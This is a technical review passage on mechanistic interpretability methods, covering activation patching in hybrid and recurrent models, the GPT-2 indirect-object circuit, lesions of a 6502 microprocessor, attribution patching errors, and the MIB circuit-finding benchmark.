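To find which recurrent layers carried the key, Kale and colleagues used two source prompts that differed only in whether the key was Alice or Bob. In the Alice run, they replaced the outputs of selected layers with those from the Bob run, let the computation continue to the attention layer, and copied the resulting vector into the base prompt. In all four hybrids they tested, replacing the layers that contributed most to the key effect weakened the lookup of Alice and produced a partial lookup of Bob.

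In the control, replacing the same number of layers that contributed almost nothing also created some of Bob's lookup, and in Nemotron-H it created nearly as much as replacing the main recurrent outputs did. But it left Alice's lookup almost intact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the attention layer needs the main recurrent outputs to find Alice, but weaker evidence that redirecting it to Bob depends on those outputs in particular.

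To find the heads that read the key, the researchers patched attention heads, much as in a transformer. They copied in the source's vector, recorded how each head's output changed, and added the changes from eight heads to an otherwise untouched base run. This reproduced about 100% of the key effect in Nemotron-H, 93% to 96% in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, and 69% to 75% in IBM's Granite-H. Holding all of the layer's heads at their original values removed the effect in Nemotron-H and Granite-H. Nemotron-3-Nano kept 36% to 39% of it, because a later attention layer can also read the key.

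Between Nano's two reading layers, 33 and 42, the key effect falls and then recovers. Most of the recovery comes from recurrent layer 37. After the researchers weakened the early key, also replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the remaining lookup. Restoring the original output recovered 57% of that loss.

All of these experiments intervened on the residual stream, the outputs that layers add to it, or attention heads. A researcher could run them with tools built for transformers by adding hooks to the recurrent layers. The division of labour they found is specific to hybrids, but the sites they used also exist in other architectures.

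### Reading facts from recurrent memory

In the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied, two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. If those layers can still look up facts, attention is not the only way the model can reach an answer. Testing this required an intervention on the recurrent state, which has no direct counterpart in a transformer.

In Mamba-2 the state works as an associative memory. Leaving out details, each layer computes

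hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜᵀ

yₜ = hₜᵀ Cₜ

Here aₜ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Each token stores a value, xₜ, under a key, Bₜ, and the current token retrieves the values whose keys match its query, Cₜ. Replacing h changes what the layer has stored without changing the query.

Kale and colleagues prepared two memory prompts with the same question, about Carol's cup, and the same answer, "hall". The only difference was that the first placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the second swapped them. The researchers copied the state from each prompt into a run where the question was about Alice's ball, in every recurrent layer after the last attention layer, and compared the results. If those layers look up Alice, the state from the second prompt should favour "kitchen". If they only pass on the memory prompt's own answer, "hall" should gain.

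"Kitchen" gained in four of the seven hybrids the researchers tested. In Nemotron-H, the exchange multiplied its odds against "garden" by 2.7 on average, and the odds rose in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places that the question did not ask about multiplied the odds by only 1.06. The effect was smaller in the other three hybrids where "kitchen" gained, with the lowest factor about 1.3. The lookup followed Alice even when the researchers rearranged the list so that her new place was in a different row.

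The swap rarely decided the answer, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" far ahead. When the researchers left out that layer's final update, the swapped memory made its own place the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories in Nemotron-H, 11 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, and fewer than 5 in the other two. This helps reconcile the result with that of Afendulev and colleagues, who found no exact retrieval through recurrence alone. Recurrent layers may be able to make an answer more likely without being able to supply it, though the two teams tested different models. Kale and colleagues also object to methods that delete a memory, because deletion puts a model in a state it never otherwise enters. Their swap uses only states that the same model produced on a matched prompt.

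A hybrid's design did not predict whether it would read its recurrent memory this way. RecurrentGemma-9B, whose state has no keys for a query to match, showed no such lookup. Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 didn't show it either, even though they have Mamba-2 memories. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did show it, although NVIDIA made that model by pruning and distilling the 12B one. The kind of content also mattered, since Nemotron-H looked up places in its recurrent memory but not room numbers, even when the numbers were shortened to a single token.

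## What is lost when no attention heads or familiar layers suggest what to test?

Activation patching tests a site and a contrast that someone has already chosen, and in transformers the architecture suggests many of those choices before the first experiment. Teams that applied patching to Mamba could still draw on what they knew about transformers. They expected a residual stream to carry information forward, looked for induction because researchers had found it in transformers, and calculated substitutes for the missing attention weights. A network with a wholly unfamiliar design would give them much less to start from.

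### What a transformer supplies in advance

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who wants to know which of them matter for a task can knock them out one at a time in 144 experiments. If two heads back each other up, so that neither matters alone, the researcher can try every pair. The number of pairs is

144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

In a model with 144 attention heads, a computer that does ten runs a second can test every pair of heads in about 17 minutes and all 487,344 groups of three in about 14 hours. A researcher can therefore try every possibility for small groups, but this soon becomes infeasible for larger ones.

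After each layer, the residual stream of GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers at each token position, and nothing in the architecture divides them into parts. If a variable occupies one direction in that vector, the researcher has to search a continuum of directions to find it. Specifying a direction in 768 dimensions takes 767 angles, and testing every combination of only ten values per angle would take 10⁷⁶⁷ runs. Subspaces of several dimensions are even harder to search for, since specifying one with eight dimensions takes 8 × 760 = 6,080 numbers.

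DAS uses gradient descent to search the continuum of possible subspaces, but the researcher must first propose a variable to locate. With attention heads, even a researcher who has no idea how the network does the task can knock out each head in turn and see which removals hurt performance.

The list is useful only if heads are sensible units. There is some reason to think they are, since each head calculates its own attention weights and adds its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution cleanly. However, a variable may still be spread over several heads or take up only part of one head's output.

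A transformer also provides attention weights. For the eleven-token mango prompt, each head has 66 of them, one for every pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position. A researcher can print them as a small table and see, for instance, that a head attends mainly to "Juana" at the last word. This pattern suggests an explanation that the researcher can test.

### How researchers found the GPT-2 small circuit

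The circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 shows how much attention heads help researchers choose what to test. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. The circuit includes 1.1% of all possible pairs of head and token position. They started at the logits and worked backwards, alternating between patching to find which heads mattered and using attention weights to guess what those heads did.

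Wang and colleagues began by path patching the direct route from each head to the logits at the last word, with replacement activations from sentences that contained three unrelated names. Replacing the contribution of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. This showed that the heads mattered, but not why. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, so the researchers guessed that each head copies whichever name it attends to. To test this, they first checked whether a head's output raised a name's logit more when the head put more attention on that name. It did, with a correlation above 0.81. They then passed the vectors for many different names through the weights that determine what a head writes. The name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They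 therefore called these heads "name movers".

The structure of an attention head also narrowed the search for why the name movers attend to the right name. A head depends on earlier layers only through its queries, keys and values. The values seemed to hold just the names for copying, and the keys for the indirect object come from early in the sentence, before anything has marked it as the answer. That left the queries at the last word. By patching the paths into those queries, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend mainly to the second mention of the subject. When they replaced these heads' contribution, the name movers paid more attention to the subject's first mention and less to the indirect object. So the four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

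One step further back, four other heads influence the values that the steering heads read. Their attention weights show that two of them attend from the second mention of the subject to the first, while the other two attend from the second mention to the word *after* the first. The latter pattern is typical of induction heads, which researchers had already described in other transformers. Wang and colleagues could therefore confirm the match with existing tests for induction heads, which use random sequences of repeated tokens.

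Attention weights can also suggest the wrong explanation. The steering heads pass on both the name "Kristi" and its position, with position having the greater effect, but their attention to the second mention of the name might suggest that they pass on only the name. Wang and colleagues found this by using prompts that changed the name and its position independently. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they also found that some of the heads that directly influence its answer don't attend to either name.

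Knowing the circuit allowed Wang and colleagues to predict an error. If the network finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, then repeating the indirect object as well should cause mistakes, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana had a good day. Kristi gave it to". On such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

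### Associative recall, and a site that was too coarse

Mamba has no attention heads, so the natural places to intervene first are the inputs and outputs of its layers. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) shows how intervening there can mislead researchers even when the result is accurate.

They studied associative recall, a standard synthetic task in which the network reads a list of key–value pairs and then one of the keys again. After

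A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the right next token is 3. The letters are the keys, the digits are the values, and the final C is the query. This is induction in its simplest form. The usual two-layer solution in a transformer marks each value's position with its key, then uses the mark to find the value.

Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer networks of seven architectures on the task, with 32 pairs in each list and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. To find where each network stored the association, they replaced the relevant key with another token, which made the network answer wrongly, and then restored the clean vector at one position in the residual stream between the two layers. If the network uses the two-layer solution, restoring the vector at the value's position should bring back the right answer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for networks whose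 vectors have 256 entries. Based is a hybrid whose layers alternate between short convolutions and a variant of attention that needs less computation.

| Network | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

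The transformer and Based behave as the two-layer solution predicts. In Mamba, restoring the value's position has no effect, while restoring the query's position fully recovers the answer. So by the end of Mamba's first layer, the query's position holds what the network needs to answer. Arora and colleagues called this "direct retrieval" to distinguish it from induction.

This was right about the layers. Mamba networks with one layer learned the task as well as those with two, reaching 96.25% accuracy at this size compared with 91.25% for two layers, while single-layer transformers failed. But the result did not explain how one layer could do the whole task, and neither did the term "direct retrieval."

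The experiment had not patched two sites inside Mamba's layers, the short convolution and the recurrence. If the convolution gathers each key with its value and the recurrence stores and retrieves them, as in the Mamba model that Wang, Ge and colleagues studied, then a single Mamba layer carries out a procedure for which a transformer needs two attention layers. The transformer's intermediate result, a value marked with its key, sits in the residual stream between those two layers, where patching can detect it. Mamba's intermediate result stays inside the layer, and the layer's output to the residual stream reflects the procedure only at the query's position. Patching between layers therefore measured the transformer partway through the procedure and Mamba only at the end, which made similar procedures look different.

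The researchers looked inside the layer because they noticed that their best recurrent networks, Mamba and Based, both contain short convolutions, which they suspected did the associating. Patching had not prompted this idea. To test it, they retrained Mamba with its convolution, which normally covers four tokens, changed in width or removed. The networks learned the task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, but failed when it covered only the current token or was absent. This test required knowing Mamba's parts and using networks small enough to retrain many times.

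Next they patched the convolution's output, which meant loading the trained weights into a slower version of Mamba that exposes its intermediate values. In one of the ten Mamba networks that performed the task to a meaningful degree, the second layer's convolution carried information about the key to the value's position, as in a transformer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution carried it one position further, to the next key. Two other teams had found the same one-token displacement in Mamba. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, and that the convolution associates keys with values while the recurrence retrieves them.

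This conclusion depends partly on counting any two-stage process of association followed by retrieval as induction. They grant that storing a pair at the following key is unusual. If induction required storage at the value, only one of the ten networks would qualify. The storage position also mattered to the search, because restoring only the value's position inside the layer would have shown no effect in nine of the ten networks.

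Later evidence mostly supports crediting the convolution. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preliminary preprint, Boesch and Wee (2026) switched the convolution on and off in small recurrent networks while keeping everything else the same. With 32 pairs to remember, the convolution raised recall from 0.15 to 0.59 in a network modelled on Mamba-2 and from 0.52 to 0.98 in one with a different kind of recurrence. They were responding partly to Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), who argued that Mamba can recover much of its recall without the convolution if the learning rate is tuned. Boesch and Wee found that this held for their second network, which reached 0.87 without a convolution after tuning, but not for the Mamba-2 version, which never got above 0.17.

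A rule such as "look at the convolution" would still have soon failed. Arora and colleagues devised a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text and a key may be any number of tokens away from its value. A convolution that covers four tokens is poorly suited to this task. Mamba networks trained on the task without convolutions scored 93.4%, and restoring the activation at the value's position between the layers now recovered most of the answer. Without its convolutions, Mamba learned a two-layer procedure like the transformer's. The right place to intervene had changed, although the recurrence was the same and the new task was only a variation on the old one.

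### Recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

Arora and colleagues chose a site that was too coarse. In the next example, both the site and the variables were easy to choose, but the search failed because the researchers did not know in what form the network stored the information.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), a recurrent design from 2014. A GRU updates its state h at each token by the rule

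hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ uₜ

Here uₜ is the proposed new content, which the network computes from the current token and the old state, and zₜ is the update gate. The gate holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state that sets how much of the entry the network overwrites.

The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. At the end of the input, everything the network has stored about the sequence must be in its state, so that is the site for the intervention. Each position has one variable, the token it contains. Csordás and colleagues expected each position to have its own linear subspace, and they used a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. If the base sequence is "X d Y c" and the source is "b 4 a 1", replacing the base's subspaces for the first and third positions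 with the source's should make the network write "b d a c". An intervention counted as successful only if the whole output sequence was correct.

| State size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DAS, one subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| DAS, one subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
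| Interventions on magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two largest networks, DAS found a separate subspace for nearly every position, as expected. In the smallest two it scored 0.00, even though those networks repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences perfectly. A second guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. When repeating a sequence, it could then look up the token it has just written and read off the one that follows. This guess explained the networks of size 256 and, in part, those of size 128, but not the smallest.

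A score of zero could have meant that DAS doesn't work on networks this small. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that don't receive their own previous output while writing. DAS scored 0.95 on these GRUs at size 64, with pairs of neighbours as the variables, so it could evidently find linear subspaces in a state of that size if they were there.

The researchers found the explanation by looking at the gates. In a network of size 1,024, the gates for different entries shut abruptly at different positions, so each token stayed fixed in its own part of the state. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed slowly and together, so each new token was written to the same entries as the one before it, but with a smaller weight. This suggested that the network encodes a token's position in the size of its contribution. The researchers called this an "onion representation" because the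 network peels off the layers one at a time.

A small example shows how this works. Let the network have two possible tokens, a and b, with a stored along the first coordinate and b along the second. The first token enters the state at a scale of 1, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.16. The sequence a, b, a gives the state

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.40)

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest coordinate, a, and removes its contribution at scale 1. This leaves (0.16, 0.40), where b is largest. Removing b at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), so the last token is a. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that works this way, in which each token's scale is also 0.4 times the previous one's, and it learned the task perfectly in all five training runs.

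Now suppose that a researcher wants to change only the third token, from a to b. The intervention should produce the state for a, b, b, which is (1.00, 0.56). Take b, a, b as the source, whose state is (0.40, 1.16). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.40, 0.40), and swapping the second gives (1.16, 1.16). Rotating the axes doesn't help, because every swap along a single axis, at any angle, lands on the circle whose diameter runs from the base to the source, and the desired state lies inside that circle. The first and third tokens share a direction and differ only in scale, so no rotation can change one without changing the other.

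The right intervention is to subtract a and add b at the scale for the third position:

(1.16, 0.40) − 0.16 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1.00, 0.56)

On the real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a formula, mainly an exponential decay, for the scale at each position. Interventions using these worked 83% of the time in networks of size 48 and 87% in networks of size 64. When the researchers held constant the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

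The magnitude interventions also scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the largest networks, although those networks keep each token in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates of the large networks also close in order, so a formula based on scale can imitate them well enough. A high score for these interventions therefore does not by itself establish that a network uses magnitudes. For the small networks, the evidence also includes the failure of both linear hypotheses, the pattern of the gates, and attempts to read the sequence from the state. At size 64, a linear readout recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, while a readout that removed one token after another recovered it 97% of the time.

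Small networks may use the same direction for a token at every position because a state with 64 entries has too little room to keep all 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions well apart. With this scheme, the network needs to distinguish only 30 directions. But it can recover the tokens only in order, because each one hides those beneath it, so the scheme would be no use as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers or state space models use it anywhere, but they point out that large language models also have to fit a great many features into a fairly small residual stream.

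Researchers could use the gates to decide what to test, as they had used attention weights in GPT-2 small. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 with a known meaning, so a researcher can plot and inspect them. Without them, researchers would have known that the network solved the task and that two hypotheses had failed, but would have had no indication of what to try next. The architecture that succeeds transformers may have gates or something equally readable, but this is not guaranteed.

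### Lesions in a microprocessor

In both of those studies, the researchers could fall back on knowing the design. Neuroscientists usually can't. To find out how much that matters, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of their field to a machine whose workings are already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which is roughly the access that interpretability researchers have to a neural network.

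The experiment closest to patching in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" was a lesion study that disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 transistors mattered for only one or two games. A researcher who found a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might mistakenly conclude that it was specialized for that game.

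Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors implement simple functions, such as the addition of binary digits, and one game may happen to need a particular addition as it starts up while another doesn't. Computer science students learn a more satisfying description at a different level, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves bytes between registers, and sends them through a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions revealed none of this, and neither did the complete wiring diagram or matching each transistor's activity to the brightness of the screen. The matching produced several transistors with clear response curves but no direct connection to brightness.

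It is debatable how much this counts against patching. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because starting a video game does not isolate any one of the processor's functions. Neuro4ML, an online course on neuroscience and machine learning, similarly suggests recording and manipulating the transistors while the player tries to move left, to trace how the controller's signal becomes a movement on the screen. The course also suggests disabling several elements together.

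Activation patching already incorporates the first of these improvements. A lesion removes a part altogether, so it flags every transistor that the machine needs to run, whereas a swap between two well-matched runs flags only what differs between them. Suppose the processor computes 3 + 4 in one run and 3 + 5 in another. Copying the bits that hold the second number from the second run into the first should change the result from 7 to 8, while copying the many parts that behave identically in both runs, such as the clock, would change nothing.

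But this experiment works only if the researcher knows to ask about addition and knows which parts hold the second number. The 6502's registers are one byte wide. If eight transistors held those eight bits, the researcher would have to find them among about 6 × 10²³ possible sets of eight from the chip's 3,510 transistors, and nothing about an individual transistor marks it as belonging to a register. Jonas and Kording also considered lesioning larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip. This would probably separate broad functions, but they object that knowing where a function sits is only a first step towards knowing how the machine performs it.

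They add that the right structure would be "reasonably easy to test" if someone had a way to hypothesise it. *Causal abstraction* likewise provides a rigorous test, but the algorithm to be tested has to come from outside the method. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (*Neuron*, 2017) describes neuroscientists' version of this difficulty in terms of hardware and software, and questions whether examining a processor is the best way to work out the process it runs. Careful study of behaviour might supply the missing hypothesis, as it did for indirect object identification, where Wang and colleagues knew before they began that dropping the repeated name would give the right answer.

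The 6502 processor is an imperfect analogy for a neural network. It is easier to analyse in that engineers designed it and gave most of its functions a definite place, whereas training may spread a function across a whole layer. But researchers can choose a neural network's inputs freely, down to a single word, while Jonas and Kording had only three games, which they could start but not play. Their result is a fair warning about single-part lesions with a poor choice of behaviour, but much weaker evidence about swaps between matched inputs.

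### Knowing when the search is over

A short list of candidate parts also helps a researcher decide when to stop searching, but only to a degree. Once Wang and colleagues had their circuit, they could knock out every head outside it, and they found that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They called this property faithfulness, and it is the obvious sign that a search has succeeded.

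*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. It argues for a stricter test using the example of a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness but have half the explanation. In GPT-2 small, a simpler version of the circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, came closer to the whole model's logit difference than the full circuit did.

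Wang and colleagues' stricter test, which they called completeness, is to knock out the same set of heads from both the circuit and the whole model and see whether the two still agree. They would have to agree for every possible set, but 26 heads have about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random sets and sets consisting of one whole class of heads gave small disagreements. A search that added heads one at a time to make the disagreement as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore reported that the circuit was not complete.

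Their list also excluded MLPs from the start, because they built it by intervening only on attention heads. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of those MLPs together left the model unable to do the task, and their contribution remained unexplained.

Researchers with a list of heads and layers at least knew which ones they had not tested. Without such a list, they have to judge from the results whether to continue, and experiments on recurrent networks show how unreliable that can be. In Mamba, restoring the activations at the query's position between layers returned the probability of the right answer to its clean value of 90.3%. By the usual standard the search was complete, but it had not tested the steps inside the layer that produced the answer. In the small GRUs, a score of 0.00 could have come from a wrong variable, a wrong site,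 an encoding that no rotation can isolate, or a search that had failed to converge. Csordás and colleagues needed a separately trained control network to rule out even one of these causes.

The researchers kept searching because the network's own accuracy was 0.97, so the information had to be in the state somewhere. That kind of evidence can show that a search is unfinished, but not that it is complete. Their magnitude interventions reached 0.87 at size 64, and the experiments don't establish whether the remaining gap of about 0.1 comes from an imperfect formula for the scale or from something else the network does.

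## Can automated search find hypotheses where researchers have none?

When researchers cannot guess which parts of a network matter for a task, a program can try all of them. Automated search starts from a computational graph, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a metric such as the logit difference. It returns a circuit, or a ranking of the graph's nodes or edges by importance. Some algorithms run every patch, others estimate the patches' effects from gradients, and others train a mask over all the parts at once.

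### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and removes edges that have little effect on the output. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value on each edge in turn with the value from the corrupted run and measures how much the network's output changes. If the change is below a threshold the researcher chose, ACDC keeps the corrupted value. Otherwise it restores the clean value. The edges that still carry clean values at the end form the circuit.

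The result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. In the toy circuit, component C needs only one of A and B. If ACDC corrupts the edge from A first, B still supplies the answer, so ACDC removes the edge from A. When it then corrupts the edge from B, the circuit no longer gives the right answer, so it keeps that edge. The resulting circuit works but leaves out A, and testing B first would have left out B instead.

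Each test also requires running the network, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a gradient estimate to discard most edges of their Mamba graph before applying ACDC to the rest.

### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching provides that estimate. Let a be the activation at a site, a + δ the value that a patch would copy in, and M the metric as a function of that activation, with the rest of the run fixed. The Taylor expansion of M around a gives the true effect of the patch:

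M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ, the gradient times the activation difference. This estimate is exact if M is linear in the activation, and becomes less accurate the more M curves between a and a + δ.

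In a network with 48 layers, a 20-token prompt has 48 × 20 = 960 residual stream sites, so an exact sweep takes 960 forward passes for each pair of prompts, in addition to the clean and corrupted runs. Attribution patching takes only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass that computes the gradient at all 960 sites.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Like the subtraction used in path patching, this relies on the residual stream being a sum. Where a network multiplies two values, as Mamba's gate does, a researcher has to derive the formula separately.

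A single gradient can give a very poor estimate of a patch's effect. Suppose a later layer uses the activation a to control a gate, and the metric is M = 10 × sigmoid(a). In the original run a is 6, so the gate is almost fully open and M is 9.975. Patching a to −6 closes the gate and lowers M to 0.025, a change of −9.95. But the gradient at 6 is only about 0.025, because the curve is nearly flat there. Multiplying it by the change in activation, δ = −12, gives an estimated change of −0.30, so a site that controls the output would rank near the bottom.

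Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example, the average gradient at five equally spaced points (6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6) is 0.82, and the estimate becomes −9.84. *MIB* describes two ways to apply this to a whole network. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input vectors step by step from one prompt to the other, so the number of passes depends only on the number of steps. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations of one layer at a time, so with five steps a 48-layer network needs 5 × 48 = 240 passes.

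### When the estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patches in five families of transformers, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
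|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The one-step correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without building the whole Hessian, which has 589,824 entries for a vector of 768 numbers. In the gate example this term is −1.77 and the corrected estimate is −2.06, still far from the true value of −9.95 because the patch is too large for one expansion to approximate well. The one-step correction also did poorly on Pythia-410M, where it overshot and more than doubled the error. The multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller steps and corrects each one, so the remaining error shrinks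 in proportion to 1/K².

On factual recall, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64% of the range, depending on the model. Researchers can therefore use the estimates to shortlist candidates, but should confirm them with real patches.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component itself, such as that of an MLP neuron's nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The type of component is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimate is reliable, and this would be even more true of components that nobody has studied.

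They propose checking each site by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score near 0 means that curvature barely affects the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The gate example scores about 6. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. On the GPT-2 task, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. One attention head in GPT-2's fifth layer ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. It was flagged with a score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

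The correction takes more compute than the basic estimate because it treats each head separately. On Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Gemma model, the one-step version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, whereas integrated gradients for every head would have taken about 25 GPU-days. The correction also assumes that the metric varies smoothly with the activation. The standard parts of a transformer satisfy this, but a new design with hard switches might not.

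### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores circuit-finding methods on four kinds of task: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. It uses four transformer language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to the whole graph. It replaces everything outside the selection with values from the corrupted run and calculates a normalised faithfulness:

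faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the network with every part corrupted. The whole network has a faithfulness of 1. The benchmark's distance score is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. The table shows part of the results.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice |
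|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patches, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trained mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, real patches did worse on Qwen than estimates of them. One likely reason is that real patches took so long to run that the benchmark used fewer examples for them. Real patches also test each edge alone, which can mislead when several edges work together. Ranking whole nodes did badly because keeping a node means keeping every edge that leaves it, so the circuits soon become large.

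The team also trained a small transformer to follow a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they could check directly whether the methods ranked the right edges highest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 and real patches scored 0.28.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the same task. Both teams matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on most of the tasks they entered. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method's distance on the indirect object task was 0.02 in GPT-2, among the best, but 0.57 in Qwen, not much better than a random ranking. The gap was the same with real patches. Since a method can do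 well on one transformer and nearly fail on another, the benchmark gives little basis for predicting how well any of these methods would rank the parts of a recurrent network.

### Learning the ranking

Scoring parts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Testing every combination of n parts would take 2ⁿ runs, so some researchers train a mask instead. The mask gives each part a weight between 0 and 1. A part with weight 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the current run and 70% from the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the network's behaviour while keeping as few parts as possible. Researchers usually tune a penalty on the number of parts and train a new mask for each circuit size.

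Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a single ranking that serves for every size. Each part has a score, which starts at 0. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number k, the number of parts to keep.
2. Add the same constant to every score and pass the results through the sigmoid function, choosing the constant so that the weights sum to k.
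3. Run the network with each part blended according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the network keeps its original answer.

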